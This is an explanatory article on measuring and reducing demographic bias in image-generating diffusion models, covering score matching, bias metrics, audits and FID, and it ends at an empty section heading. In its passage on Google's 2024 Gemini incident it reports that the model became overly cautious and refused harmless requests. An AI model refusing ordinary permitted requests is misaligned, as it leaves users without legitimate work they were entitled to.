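# Reducing bias in image-generating diffusion models: distribution constraints compared with reweighting and resampling

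## How diffusion models pick up the proportions of their training data

A diffusion model is a neural network that generates images by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 work this way. The model learns from a large collection of images what a face or a street looks like, and it also picks up how often each kind of person appears. If most of the surgeons in the photographs are men, most of the surgeons it generates will be men too. The results can be very lopsided. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited eight text-to-image models and found that four generated mostly male faces and two generated more than 80% female ones.

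Diffusion models tend to match the proportions of their training data. Researchers who want other proportions have mostly tried one of three methods. They give some training images more weight than others, change how often images enter training or which generated images they keep, or impose a condition on the generated images as a group.

Suppose someone trains a diffusion model on 10,000 face photographs, 9,000 of women and 1,000 of men, and wants the generated faces to be half women and half men. A group's share is the fraction of generated images that belong to it, and the target distribution is the set of desired shares, here one half each. Ordinary training doesn't use the target, so a perfectly trained model would generate 10% men, or about 100 in every 1,000 images.

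### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Training starts from a clean photograph $x_0$. A fixed procedure, the forward process, shrinks the pixel values slightly, adds a little Gaussian noise, and repeats this for $T$ steps (typically 1,000) until nothing recognisable remains. Since a sum of Gaussian noises is again Gaussian, one can jump straight to any step $t$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon$$

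Here $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise, and the noise schedule $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ increases.

Running the process backwards requires knowing, at each noise level, in which direction a noisy image becomes more probable. That direction is the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x)$, the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. Nobody can compute it directly, because nobody has a formula for the density of photographs. The way round this is to train a network on a target that anyone can compute for each photograph separately. Up to a constant factor, the denoising loss that Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, use is

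$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_0,\,x_t}\Big[\,c(t)\,\big\|\,s_\theta(x_t,t)-\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0)\,\big\|^2\Big]$$

- $x_0$ is a clean photograph, picked at random from the training collection.
- $t$ is a noise level, also picked at random.
- $x_t$ is the photograph with that much noise on it.
- $s_\theta(x_t,t)$ is the network's estimate of the score.
- $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, which training adjusts.
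- $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(x_t\mid x_0)$ points from the noisy image back towards the photograph it came from; it equals $-\varepsilon/\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$, so the network is in effect guessing the noise.
- $c(t)$ is a positive number that sets how much each noise level counts.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the random picks.

Each training target comes from one photograph, but the network learns the score of the whole population. It receives only $x_t$, and many photographs could have produced the same noisy image. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of the targets for those photographs, and that average is the score. The average is taken over the training collection, so where a noisy image fits a man's face and a woman's face equally well, the women's photographs count nine times as much as the men's.

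To generate an image, the program draws pure noise $x_T$ and applies the following step from $t=T$ down to 1:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\Big(x_t + (1-\alpha_t)\,s_\theta(x_t,t)\Big) + \sigma_t z$$

where $\alpha_t=\bar\alpha_t/\bar\alpha_{t-1}$, $z$ is new noise and $\sigma_t$ sets its size. Each step moves the image a short way along the score, rescales it and puts a little noise back. Later samplers manage with as few as 20 steps. There are other ways to train as well, such as flow matching, but *Rethinking the Diffusion Model from a Langevin Perspective* (2026) derives them all from a single maximum-likelihood objective, so what follows is not peculiar to one recipe.

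### Why the fit includes group shares

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions $p$ and $q$ it is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]$$

The divergence is the average, over draws from $p$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each draw's probability under $p$ to its probability under $q$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are equal, and it depends on their order. If $p$ is the training shares of 90% and 10% and $q$ is an even split, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)\approx 0.37$ nats. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives about 0.51 nats.

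Song and colleagues proved that for one particular choice of $c(t)$ the loss is an upper bound on $D(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$, apart from terms that training cannot change. Lowering the loss therefore pushes the model's distribution towards that of the data. The divergence is exactly the sum of the divergence between the group shares and the average divergence within the groups, and neither term can be negative. A model that generated men in half of its images would thus stay at least 0.37 nats away from the example's training data, however good its faces were, so the training loss penalizes the equal split that the user wants.

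Common practice departs slightly from the theorem. The recipe in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) drops the theoretical weighting, so that low noise levels count for less. *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) describes the result as a reweighted likelihood bound that gives much better images. The change in weighting makes no difference for a network flexible enough to represent the true score, because the true score minimizes the loss at every noise level. Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024) prove in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training* that the likelihood bound, the KL divergence over the whole noising process and the squared score loss have the same solution. Real networks are less flexible, so the weighting affects where their errors occur.

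Zhang, Key and colleagues (2022) show in *Towards Healing the Blindness of Score Matching* that the score of clean data contains almost no information about proportions. Where only women's photographs have any density, the density of the collection is 0.9 times that of women's photographs. The logarithm turns the 0.9 into an added constant, whose gradient is zero. In their illustration, two mixtures of the same well-separated bell curves, one with proportions of 20/80 and the other 80/20, have practically identical scores wherever there is data. This leaves open how a network that learns only scores gets the proportions right.

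The answer lies in the noise. As Dennehy, Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity*, point out, the forward process leaves group shares alone: a collection with 10% men is still 10% men after noising. The score of the noisy collection is then a mix of the two groups' own scores,

$$\nabla\log p_t(x)= r_W(x)\,\nabla\log p_t^{W}(x)+r_M(x)\,\nabla\log p_t^{M}(x),\qquad r_M(x)=\frac{0.1\,p_t^{M}(x)}{p_t(x)}$$

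where $W$ and $M$ mark women and men, and $r_M(x)$ is the probability that the noisy image $x$ came from a man's photograph ($r_W$ is the same for women). On clean images $r_M$ is practically 0 or 1, and the 0.1 has no visible effect. At intermediate noise levels the groups overlap, $r_M$ takes values in between, and the share becomes part of what the network has to learn.

*Training Unbiased Diffusion Models from Biased Dataset* (Kim, Na and colleagues, 2024) includes a toy case with the same proportions as the running example. It has two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, one centred at (−2, −2) with 90% of the points and the other at (2, 2) with 10%. If the split were even, a point midway between the centres would be equally likely to have come from either cloud. With the 90/10 split, the equally likely point is about 14% of the way from the midpoint to the smaller cloud's centre, and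 once noising has halved the signal, it is about 55% of the way. A noisy point therefore has to look distinctly like a member of the smaller group before that group's score dominates.

Dennehy and colleagues prove that, for mixtures of Gaussians and under mild conditions, the error in the shares is of the same order as the denoising loss. They also define an index of how much the loss changes when the shares change. The squared error in a share is at most the loss divided by this index, so a model with a low index can have a small loss and still get the shares wrong. A poor noise schedule can lower the index.

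Experimental evidence from photographs supports the same conclusion as the Gaussian case. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models without prompts on CelebA, a set of more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. They then used the same classifier to label held-out photographs and 10,000 generated images. For clear-cut attributes such as "male", the frequencies in the two sets differed by only 0.71 percentage points on average. With an error of that size, the model in the running example would generate between 9% and 11% men. However, CelebA is 42% male, and the proportion of a group with only 1,000 photographs may well be harder to reproduce.

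### Prompts and guidance

Most people steer these models with text. A separate network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into a list of numbers, which the diffusion network receives together with the noisy image. The diffusion network then learns the score of images that go with a given text, so the proportions it picks up are conditional on the text. For "a photo of a doctor", it learns the proportions among training images with similar captions, whatever the proportions in the whole collection.

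Following the conditional score alone tends to give images that match the prompt loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance. During training, the program now and then replaces the text with an empty "null" prompt $\varnothing$, so that one network learns the score both with and without text. During generation it combines the two:

$$\tilde s(x_t,t,y)=s_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big(s_\theta(x_t,t,y)-s_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\big)$$

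where $y$ is the prompt and $\gamma$ is the guidance scale, which the user chooses. At $\gamma=1$ this is the plain conditional score. Larger values exaggerate whatever separates images with this prompt from images in general, which improves quality and fidelity to the prompt at the expense of variety. (Some papers shift the scale so that 0 means no guidance.) For the question of group shares, the important point is that at $\gamma>1$ the model no longer follows the score that it learned from the data, and the KL argument above stops applying.

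### Where bias can enter

*The Bias Amplification Paradox* asks why models that fit their data by maximum likelihood would amplify its biases instead of just representing them. Part of the answer is that fitting the data is only one of several stages.

Data collection probably matters most. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in a web collection of some 400 million captioned images and found 42% men and 35% women, with the rest mixed or unclear. For more than 2,000 words such as "sailor" and "client", they compared the share of women in matching images from the collection with the share in images Stable Diffusion generated for that word. A straight-line fit explained about 64% of the variation between words. The Stable Diffusion versions they tested were trained on subsets of a larger sister collection, so the true link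 may be somewhat stronger. The remaining variation could come from subtler patterns in the data or from the model itself.

Filtering changes the proportions again. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filters against violent and sexual images cut the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and that of "man" by only 6%. A model trained on the filtered images produced almost exclusively men for the prompt "a ceo". Removal rates like these would move the running example only from 10% to about 10.8% men, so the shift within one prompt can evidently be much larger than the average shift over a whole dataset. OpenAI suspected that the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often and that the filtering classifiers were themselves biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats the second suspicion for the later model.

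The text encoder adds associations from its own training. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a text encoder from CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions. Girrbach and colleagues found that the gender associations of CLIP models followed their training data about as closely as Stable Diffusion's output did. The encoder's representation of "nurse" may therefore be skewed towards women before the diffusion network processes it.

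Training error is the gap between the score a network learned and the true score. In the CelebA experiments, a smaller network's outputs deviated further from the training proportions than a large one's. Approximations during generation also shift the proportions. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fixed and varied only the number of sampling steps. The share of men among its portraits of lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%. The researchers suggest that the distribution a model has learned is the one it generates with a very large number of steps.

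*Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits total bias into model bias, which is present at a fixed reference guidance scale, and guidance bias, which appears as the user moves away from that scale and usually favours the majority.

### Three places to intervene

Someone who wants half men from the 10,000 photographs can act in three places.

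- **The training data or the loss.** Changing which photographs the network receives, or how much each one counts, changes the distribution that training fits. A constraint on the generated population can also enter here, as an extra term in the loss.
- **The trained model's weights.** Fine-tuning starts from the finished base model, the one that generates 10% men, and adjusts it until the shares come closer to the target. This avoids training from scratch but can damage what the model already does well.
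- **The generation step or its outputs.** The weights stay as they are, and the correction goes into the prompt, into the score at each step, or into the choice of which finished images to keep.

The choice of method depends partly on access, since only those who hold the training data can change it, while anyone who can run a model can discard some of the images it generates. It also depends on where the bias arises, because balancing the training images does not prevent a shift that appears only when a user raises the guidance scale.

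## Defining and measuring bias in generated images

Comparing these interventions requires a number for how biased a model is. Most researchers use the gap between the group shares in the generated images and a target distribution. For a single group that is a subtraction. The base model in the running example generates 10% men against a target of 50%, so its bias for men is −40 percentage points. With more groups there are more gaps, and a formula has to combine them. Write $p_i$ for the model's share of group $i$ and $q_i$ for the target share. Two common formulas, with their values for the running example, are

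$$\text{total variation}=\tfrac12\sum_i |p_i-q_i|=\tfrac12\,(0.4+0.4)=0.4$$

$$\text{L2 distance}=\sqrt{\sum_i (p_i-q_i)^2}=\sqrt{0.4^2+0.4^2}\approx 0.57$$

Total variation is the easiest measure to interpret because it is the fraction of images that would have to change group for the shares to match the target, here 400 in every 1,000.

The KL divergence, about 0.37 nats here, is also a common measure. The order of the two distributions matters most when a group disappears. If the model stopped generating men, $D(p\,\|\,q)$ would rise only to 0.69 nats, but $D(q\,\|\,p)$ would be infinite.

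*Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision* (Choi, Grover and colleagues, 2019), better known for its method of weighting training images, calls the L2 distance the "fairness discrepancy". It averages the attribute classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels, but the two give the same result if the classifier is always certain and right. Because the L2 distance squares the gaps, one large gap counts for more than many small ones. A total variation of 0.4 spread evenly over ten groups gives an L2 distance of 0.25, so values from two papers are comparable only if both use the same formula and the same groups.

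### Bias relative to what

The even split in the running example is a chosen target, and the same model can look very different under other comparisons. Suppose the 10,000 photographs all showed nurses, and the trained model generated 7% men. That is 43 percentage points below an even split. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026) cites US labour statistics in which 87% of registered nurses are women, so the model is only 6 points below the 13% share of men in those statistics.

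| Compared with | Share of men there | Gap for a model that generates 7% men |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10% | −3 points |
| Population (US nurses) | 13% | −6 points |
| Parity (equal shares) | 50% | −43 points |

The gap between the generated images and the training data depends only on how well the model learned. The gap from the population also includes any errors in collecting the data, and the gap from parity includes inequality in the profession.

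Zhang and colleagues explain that comparing generated images with the data lets researchers measure how far a model shifts the proportions without first agreeing on the right ones. The bias of the generated images is the share in those images minus the ideal share, and the bias of the data is the share in the data minus the same ideal share. Subtracting one bias from the other cancels the ideal share.

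Amplification is a different quantity again. A model amplifies bias if it is further from parity than its data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compute it as

$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images. For the nurses this is $|93-50|-|90-50|=3$ points. The formula ignores direction. A model that generated 95% men from the same photographs would score only 5 points, although it would have turned the data upside down. Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations in which the majority flips in this way.

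"Amplification" is also used more loosely. Gupta and Brown use "amplification gap" to mean the difference between a model's images and the workforce, so a model that copied its training data perfectly could still have a large gap if that data differed from the workforce.

### Shares within a prompt and combined groups

The share of each group in a text-to-image model's output depends on the prompt. A model that generated only men for "surgeon" and only women for "nurse" would look perfectly balanced over the two prompts together, even though neither prompt gave a balanced result. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 generated 70.6% men over four neutral prompts, but 99.2% for "a human being" and 27.5% for "someone".

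Many papers therefore state the target prompt by prompt. *LightFair* (2025), which describes a method for fine-tuning text encoders, requires

$$P(i\mid c)=P(j\mid c)\quad\text{for all groups } i \text{ and } j$$

where $c$ is a prompt that leaves the attribute open, such as "photo portrait of a doctor". The paper's name for this condition is "equalized odds", which in work on classifiers means something else (equal error rates for all groups). *LightFair* adds a requirement that images of every group be equally good, which no measure of shares can check.

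Measuring attributes separately can also hide bias in their combinations. Suppose half of a model's images showed men with light skin and the other half showed women with dark skin. Against targets of 50% for each gender and each skin tone, both attributes would have a total variation of zero. Against a target of 25% for each of the four combinations, the total variation would be 0.5. Balestrio found that prompts that produced more women also produced darker measured skin tones, and suspected that make-up in the images explained part of the link.

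Measuring bias across combinations of attributes takes many more images. Two genders, four racial categories and three age bands make 24 groups, so a sample of 1,000 holds about 42 images of each if the shares are equal. The 95% margin of error on each share is then about 1.2 percentage points, nearly a third of the share. Perhaps for this reason, experiments on combined groups tend to use only a few, such as the four that Kim and colleagues use to illustrate their method on CelebA.

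### From a prompt to an estimate

Nobody can read a model's shares off its weights. Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, describe the measurement formally. For a prompt $x$, the model generates a random image $Y$. An annotator $\phi$, in practice an attribute classifier, assigns the image to a group. The share of group $i$ is then

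$$p_i(x)=\Pr\big(\phi(Y)=i\big)$$

and one estimates it by generating many images and counting. (Their own method goes further and sets a target for the joint distribution of a whole set of outputs.) The definition already contains two choices that people make before any counting starts, the prompt and the annotator, and both can change the result considerably.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change the measured bias. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) gave Stable Diffusion four prompts with nearly the same meaning. Human labellers classified 18.6% of the faces as women for "a photo with the face of an individual" and 54.8% for "a photo with the face of a person". An audit that used only one of these two prompts could therefore have found either that women were heavily underrepresented or that they made up about half of the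 faces.

For a measured share near one half, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 images and 11 with 20. Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the male share across five phrasings, with 20 images for each. The average rose from 9.6 points for the oldest model they tested to 13.3 for the newest. For an evenly split occupation, chance alone would produce about 11 points, so much of the measured variation may be sampling noise.

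Chance also makes balanced models look biased, because total variation counts a deviation in either direction. A perfectly balanced model has an average total variation of about 0.09 in samples of 20 images.

Then comes the classifier. Take one that recognises 90% of men and 98% of women correctly, and a corrected model that really does generate half men. Let

- $m$ be the true share of men,
- $r$ the share of images that the classifier labels as men,
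- $a_M$ and $a_W$ the fractions of men and of women that it labels correctly.

The images with the label "man" are the men it recognised plus the women it got wrong:

$$r=a_M\,m+(1-a_W)(1-m)=0.90\times0.5+0.02\times0.5=0.46$$

The classifier reports 46% men when the truth is 50%. Solving for $m$ undoes the error:

$$m=\frac{r-(1-a_W)}{a_M+a_W-1}=\frac{0.46-0.02}{0.88}=0.50$$

With 1,000 images, the uncorrected estimate has a 95% interval of about 42.9% to 49.1%. The interval excludes the true value, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the model generates too few men. Generating more images would only narrow the interval around the same wrong value. The correction moves the interval to between 46.5% and 53.5% and widens it slightly, because dividing by 0.88 also enlarges the sampling error. The accuracies are uncertain too. If the 90% came from only 200 photographs of men, the standard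 error of the corrected share would rise from 1.8 to about 2.2 points.

The size of the error depends on the model being tested. For the base model, which generates 10% men, the same classifier reports 10.8%. The men it misses make up 1% of all images and the women it mistakes for men make up 1.8%, so the two errors partly cancel. The error is larger after a successful correction. If someone adjusts the model until the classifier reports 50% men, the true share is 54.5%. A comparison of two methods would therefore rank one that reached 54% above one that reached exactly 50%.

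To test how much this matters in practice, Teo and colleagues had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces from each of two generative adversarial networks (an older kind of image generator) and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion, then compared these labels with the output of several classifiers. One of the adversarial networks, StyleGAN2, generated 64.2% women. With a classifier whose average accuracy was about 97%, the estimate was 61.0%, a relative error of 4.98%. The correction above, for which they also derive a confidence interval, reduced the error to 0.62%. With a weaker classifier, whose accuracy was 86%, the estimate was 53.2%, which made a clearly skewed generator look close to balanced. For Stable Diffusion, the relative error reached 9.14% on one prompt, even though the classifier's average accuracy was 98.7%.

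These errors are larger than some published improvements in fairness. Teo and colleagues calculate that the weighting method of Choi and colleagues improved gender fairness by 2.35% over its baseline, and that two later methods improved on it by 0.32% and 0.75%. Those gains may still be real, since the same classifier measured both methods in each comparison and part of its error may cancel. But gains of under 1% mean little without correcting for classifier error. The correction assumes that a classifier is as accurate on generated faces as on the real photographs used to test it, which Teo and colleagues found to be approximately true for their generators.

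Some attributes are harder to measure than others, regardless of the classifier's average accuracy. In the CelebA experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the gap between data and generated images was 0.71 points for clear-cut attributes but 3.25 points for attributes that lie on a spectrum, such as "young" or "smiling". They attribute the difference to the classifier's decision boundary. Many faces lie near the boundary between young and not young, so a slight change in the images relabels a lot of them, whereas few faces lie near the boundary between wearing glasses and not wearing them. The reported shift therefore depends partly on where the boundary is.

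### Whether models amplify the bias in their data

Stable Diffusion's images often appear more gender-imbalanced than its training data. Seshadri and colleagues compared the two for 62 occupations. For each occupation, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, took 500 training images whose captions mentioned the occupation, and used CLIP to label the gender of the people in both sets. On average, the model amplified the imbalance by 12.6 percentage points.

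Most of the difference came from the wording of the prompts and captions. The prompts never mentioned gender, but 59.5% of the captions did, more often when the person's gender was unusual for the job. Captions gave the gender of 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. A search for "mechanic" therefore returns many pictures of women that the model learned to associate with "female mechanic", and these pictures have less influence on what it generates for "mechanic" alone.

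Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer step by step. Leaving out captions with gender words reduced the amplification to 8.7 points. Choosing captions that resembled the prompts reduced it to 6.8, and doing both reduced it to 4.4. When they used the training captions themselves as prompts, 0.7 points remained. That figure somewhat understates the amplification, since a caption containing "female" practically dictates the result. The figure was 2.1 for captions without gender words.

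Stable Diffusion seems to mostly reproduce the group proportions that go with a given kind of text, perhaps with a small amount of amplification. This agrees with the likelihood argument for why diffusion models copy group shares. Users still get the more lopsided images, whatever the cause, because they write short prompts. The baseline is also hard to determine because it depends on the kind of text. Roos and colleagues did not try to estimate one for their portraits of lawyers, and studied only how the share of men changed with the sampling settings.

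### Audits of deployed models

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2023), an early large audit, found that men and white people dominated the output of Stable Diffusion and other models. The audit used 146 prompts with 30 images each, according to *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026). In a Bloomberg test cited in *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025), 7% of the doctors generated by Stable Diffusion were women, compared with 39% of actual doctors.

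More recent audits show that gender bias no longer always favours men. In January 2026, Balestrio tested two commercial systems with four neutral prompts, generating 400 images per prompt on each. GPT Image 1.5 favoured men, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image generated 93.7% women. With 1,600 images per system, these differences are too large for chance or plausible classifier error to explain. Balestrio tested both systems as black boxes, so the audit can't show which component is responsible, or whether the bias comes from training data or later adjustments.

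Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations with four versions of Stable Diffusion, and 76.4% showed men. The male share was 77% for versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81% for SDXL and 70% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Compared with the US workforce, the models underrepresented women by 20 to 31 percentage points on average. The most extreme case was social workers, 82% of whom are women, compared with 22% in the images from version 2.1.

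Only one person checked the classifier, agreeing with it on 48 of 50 images. That result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The check also does not give separate accuracies for men and women, so nobody could apply the correction. Even so, it is very unlikely that the classifier was wrong often enough for the measured 76% to be an even split in reality.

Audits of the same model can produce conflicting results. *BiasIG* (2026) tested eight models, including SDXL, and reports that all except Stable Diffusion 1.5 were fairly balanced on sex. Gupta and Brown found that SDXL's images were the most male of the four versions they tested, and *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* also found that SDXL favoured men. The audits used different prompts and scores, which may explain the conflict, since prompt wording strongly affects the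 shares of men and women.

The findings on race are more consistent. *BiasIG* reports that the newer models did considerably worse on racial diversity than on sex. In Balestrio's test, the classifier labelled about 96% of the people from Gemini and 97% of those from GPT Image as white, and it labelled nobody in Gemini's 1,600 images as Black. For Gupta and Brown's occupational prompts, the white share was lower, at 59%, but it rose from 57% in the oldest version to 62% in the newest.

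The audit by Mucher and colleagues is the most detailed on race. They used 50 occupations, 50 American places and 50 surnames, generated 100 images for each with three models, and compared the racial shares for each prompt with US census figures. The average total variation was 0.31 for Flux Schnell and for Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Chance alone would give at most about 0.08 with five categories and 100 images, so most of the difference from the census is not due to chance. All three models generated too few Black people, and Imagen fell short of the census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%.

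A ranking by total variation can mislead, however. Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census partly because it generated many Asian faces, which would count in its favour if the reference were the world population. Group shares also don't measure skin tone or how similar the images within a group are. Stable Diffusion produced the darkest and most varied skin tones. Among faces labelled Black, average lightness on a scale from 0 to 100 was 31.5 for Stable Diffusion, 48.0 for Flux and 50.1 for Imagen. In all three models, images of Black people resembled one another more than images of other groups did.

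It's also unclear how well such metrics match the bias that viewers notice. Klassert, Ulges and Fu (*BAFIS*, 2026) collected human ratings of bias in images from five models, including Midjourney v6.1 and DALL·E 3, and found that the established metrics only partly agreed with these ratings.

### Reading gender and race from a picture

Every figure above depends on a person or a classifier assigning a group to a face. A generated face belongs to no real person, so there is no self-report or record to check the label against. An audit can therefore measure only perceived gender or race. This is arguably the right measure for questions of representation, since viewers also have only the image to go by.

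But viewers sometimes disagree about the race of the person in an image. Two members of Mucher and colleagues' team labelled the same 300 images by race. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.79. Agreement between the humans and the AI model that labelled the full set was 0.72. For the Hispanic category, agreement among all three was only 0.46, and in most disputes another rater had labelled the face white. This low agreement weakens any claim about how many Hispanic people a model generates. It also limits how well a correction for classifier error can work, because the formula needs a true label for each test image. Where raters differ, the corrected share at best estimates what an average rater would have said.

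Another problem with gender labels is that nearly all audits use only two categories, which leaves out non-binary people. Seshadri and colleagues considered inferring non-binary gender from appearance but decided against it because it would risk misrepresenting a marginalised group.

Some researchers measure skin tone instead, which has a physical basis. Balestrio corrected each image for its lighting, masked out eyes, lips and brows, and matched the remaining colour to standard scales, but blush and contouring on women's faces still shifted the readings. Measuring skin tone avoids disagreements about categories but introduces disagreements about how to account for lighting and make-up, and skin tone is not the same thing as race.

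### Who sets the target

Technical papers mostly leave the choice of target distribution to the user. Jiang and colleagues state that they take no position on which targets are better. Choi and colleagues define the target with a reference set, a small collection of images that represents the desired distribution, instead of listing each group's share. This is convenient when nobody has labels for the groups, but whoever assembles the collection still has to decide what the target should be. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a dataset free of bias may not exist.

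Matching reality makes the images accurate, and official statistics are easier to defend than a preference. But accurate images can also perpetuate past exclusion. Mucher and colleagues give the example of American lawyers, 5% of whom are Black, and ask whether a model should reflect that figure or depict a more equal future. They leave the answer to the schools and other institutions that buy these systems.

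The choice also raises legal questions in the United States. The Supreme Court has called racial balancing "patently unconstitutional", and Mucher and colleagues argue that a public body that required an AI company to meet demographic targets might be compelling speech. They think measuring the shares and publishing the results is legally safer.

In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot showed what can go wrong when a target is applied too widely. Users who asked for historical scenes received images of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and others found that the system apparently refused to generate white people (Gizmodo, 2024). Critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke", according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). Google paused the generation of images of people about three weeks after launch.

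Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan apologised in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes the two causes he gave. First, Google's effort to make the system show a wide range of people "failed to account for cases that should clearly not ...". Second, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

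The first cause was a target that depended too little on the prompt. A varied group is a reasonable default for "a doctor" but plainly wrong for a German soldier in 1943. The framework of Jiang and colleagues allows a different target for each prompt, although they mostly use a single one. Any method that pushes every prompt towards the same shares would repeat Google's mistake, even if it matched those shares accurately.

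## Measuring image quality when group proportions change

Correcting a model's group shares can damage its images, so researchers usually report a quality score alongside the shares. The most common score is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far a collection of generated images is from a reference collection of real ones. A lower FID is better. But FID also depends on the group shares, so a correction can raise or lower it without changing the quality of any image.

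### How FID works

A program first passes both collections through Inception-V3, a neural network that learned to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. The network turns each image into 2,048 numbers, its features. The program then approximates each collection's features by a Gaussian and computes the distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\text{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

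- $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average features of the reference images and the generated images.
- $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are the covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies and which features vary together.
- $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

Group shares affect both terms. If men's and women's faces have different average features, increasing the share of men in a collection changes its overall average and its spread.

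### Perfect images with different scores

Suppose each image had a single feature, with mean +1 for women, mean −1 for men and variance 1 within each group. A collection in which a fraction $m$ are men then has mean $1-2m$ and variance $1+4m(1-m)$, where the second part of the variance comes from the gap between the groups. With one feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. A 90/10 mix has mean 0.8 and variance 1.36, and an even mix has mean 0 and variance 2, so the distance between them is

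$$(0.8-0)^2+\big(\sqrt{1.36}-\sqrt{2}\big)^2\approx 0.64+0.06=0.70$$

The table applies this to three versions of the model in the running example. The third has a flaw, perhaps a slight blur, that adds 0.5 to every image's feature.

| Model | Men | Distance to a balanced reference set | Distance to the original photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, perfect images | 10% | 0.70 | 0 |
| Debiased model, perfect images | 50% | 0 | 0.70 |
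| Debiased model, flawed images | 50% | 0.25 | 0.15 |

The flawed model scores better than the base model against the balanced set, even though all its images are worse. Against the original photographs, it also scores better than the debiased model with perfect images, because the flaw happens to move the average back towards the women's average. The choice of reference set can therefore determine which model looks best. Standard practice is to compare with the training data, which puts a debiased model at a disadvantage.

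The distance also shrinks quickly as the shares approach the target. A model that generated 40% men would be only 0.04 from the balanced set, so FID detects small imbalances poorly.

For real faces, the strength of the effect depends on how far apart the groups are in Inception's features. *Fair GANs through model rebalancing for extremely imbalanced class distributions* (2023) measured this distance on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs, using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a related score that compares the same features without assuming that they are Gaussian. The distance was larger between two racial groups than between two separate samples of one group. The paper advises against Inception-based scores when no balanced reference set is available.

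Resampling alone can change FID greatly. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) changed only which StyleGAN2 faces they included. When they matched the frequencies of Inception's top predicted categories to those of the real photographs, FID fell from 5.30 to 4.70. They then generated 250,000 candidates, tuned a sampling weight for each to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images with those weights. FID fell to 1.78, 66% below the original score. When they measured the change with CLIP features instead of Inception's, the drop was only 4%. The images with the highest weights had visible flaws about as often as those with the lowest.

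These experiments changed the proportions of ImageNet categories, not of men and women. But ImageNet has no category for people or faces, so Inception classifies portraits by things like bow ties, seat belts and mortarboards, some of which probably correlate with gender. For the same reason, FID can miss damage to the face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that, averaged over all the images, FID was most sensitive to regions outside the face. They recommend confirming any improvement with features from a network that was not trained on ImageNet labels.

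Published comparisons have the same ambiguity. Khalafi and colleagues measured FID against a balanced subset of CelebA and found 19.6 for an ordinary model and 11.6 for one trained under a distribution constraint. They correctly describe the score as an approximate measure of closeness to the unbiased distribution, but it does not separate gains in balance from gains in the quality of the faces.

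### Scoring each group separately

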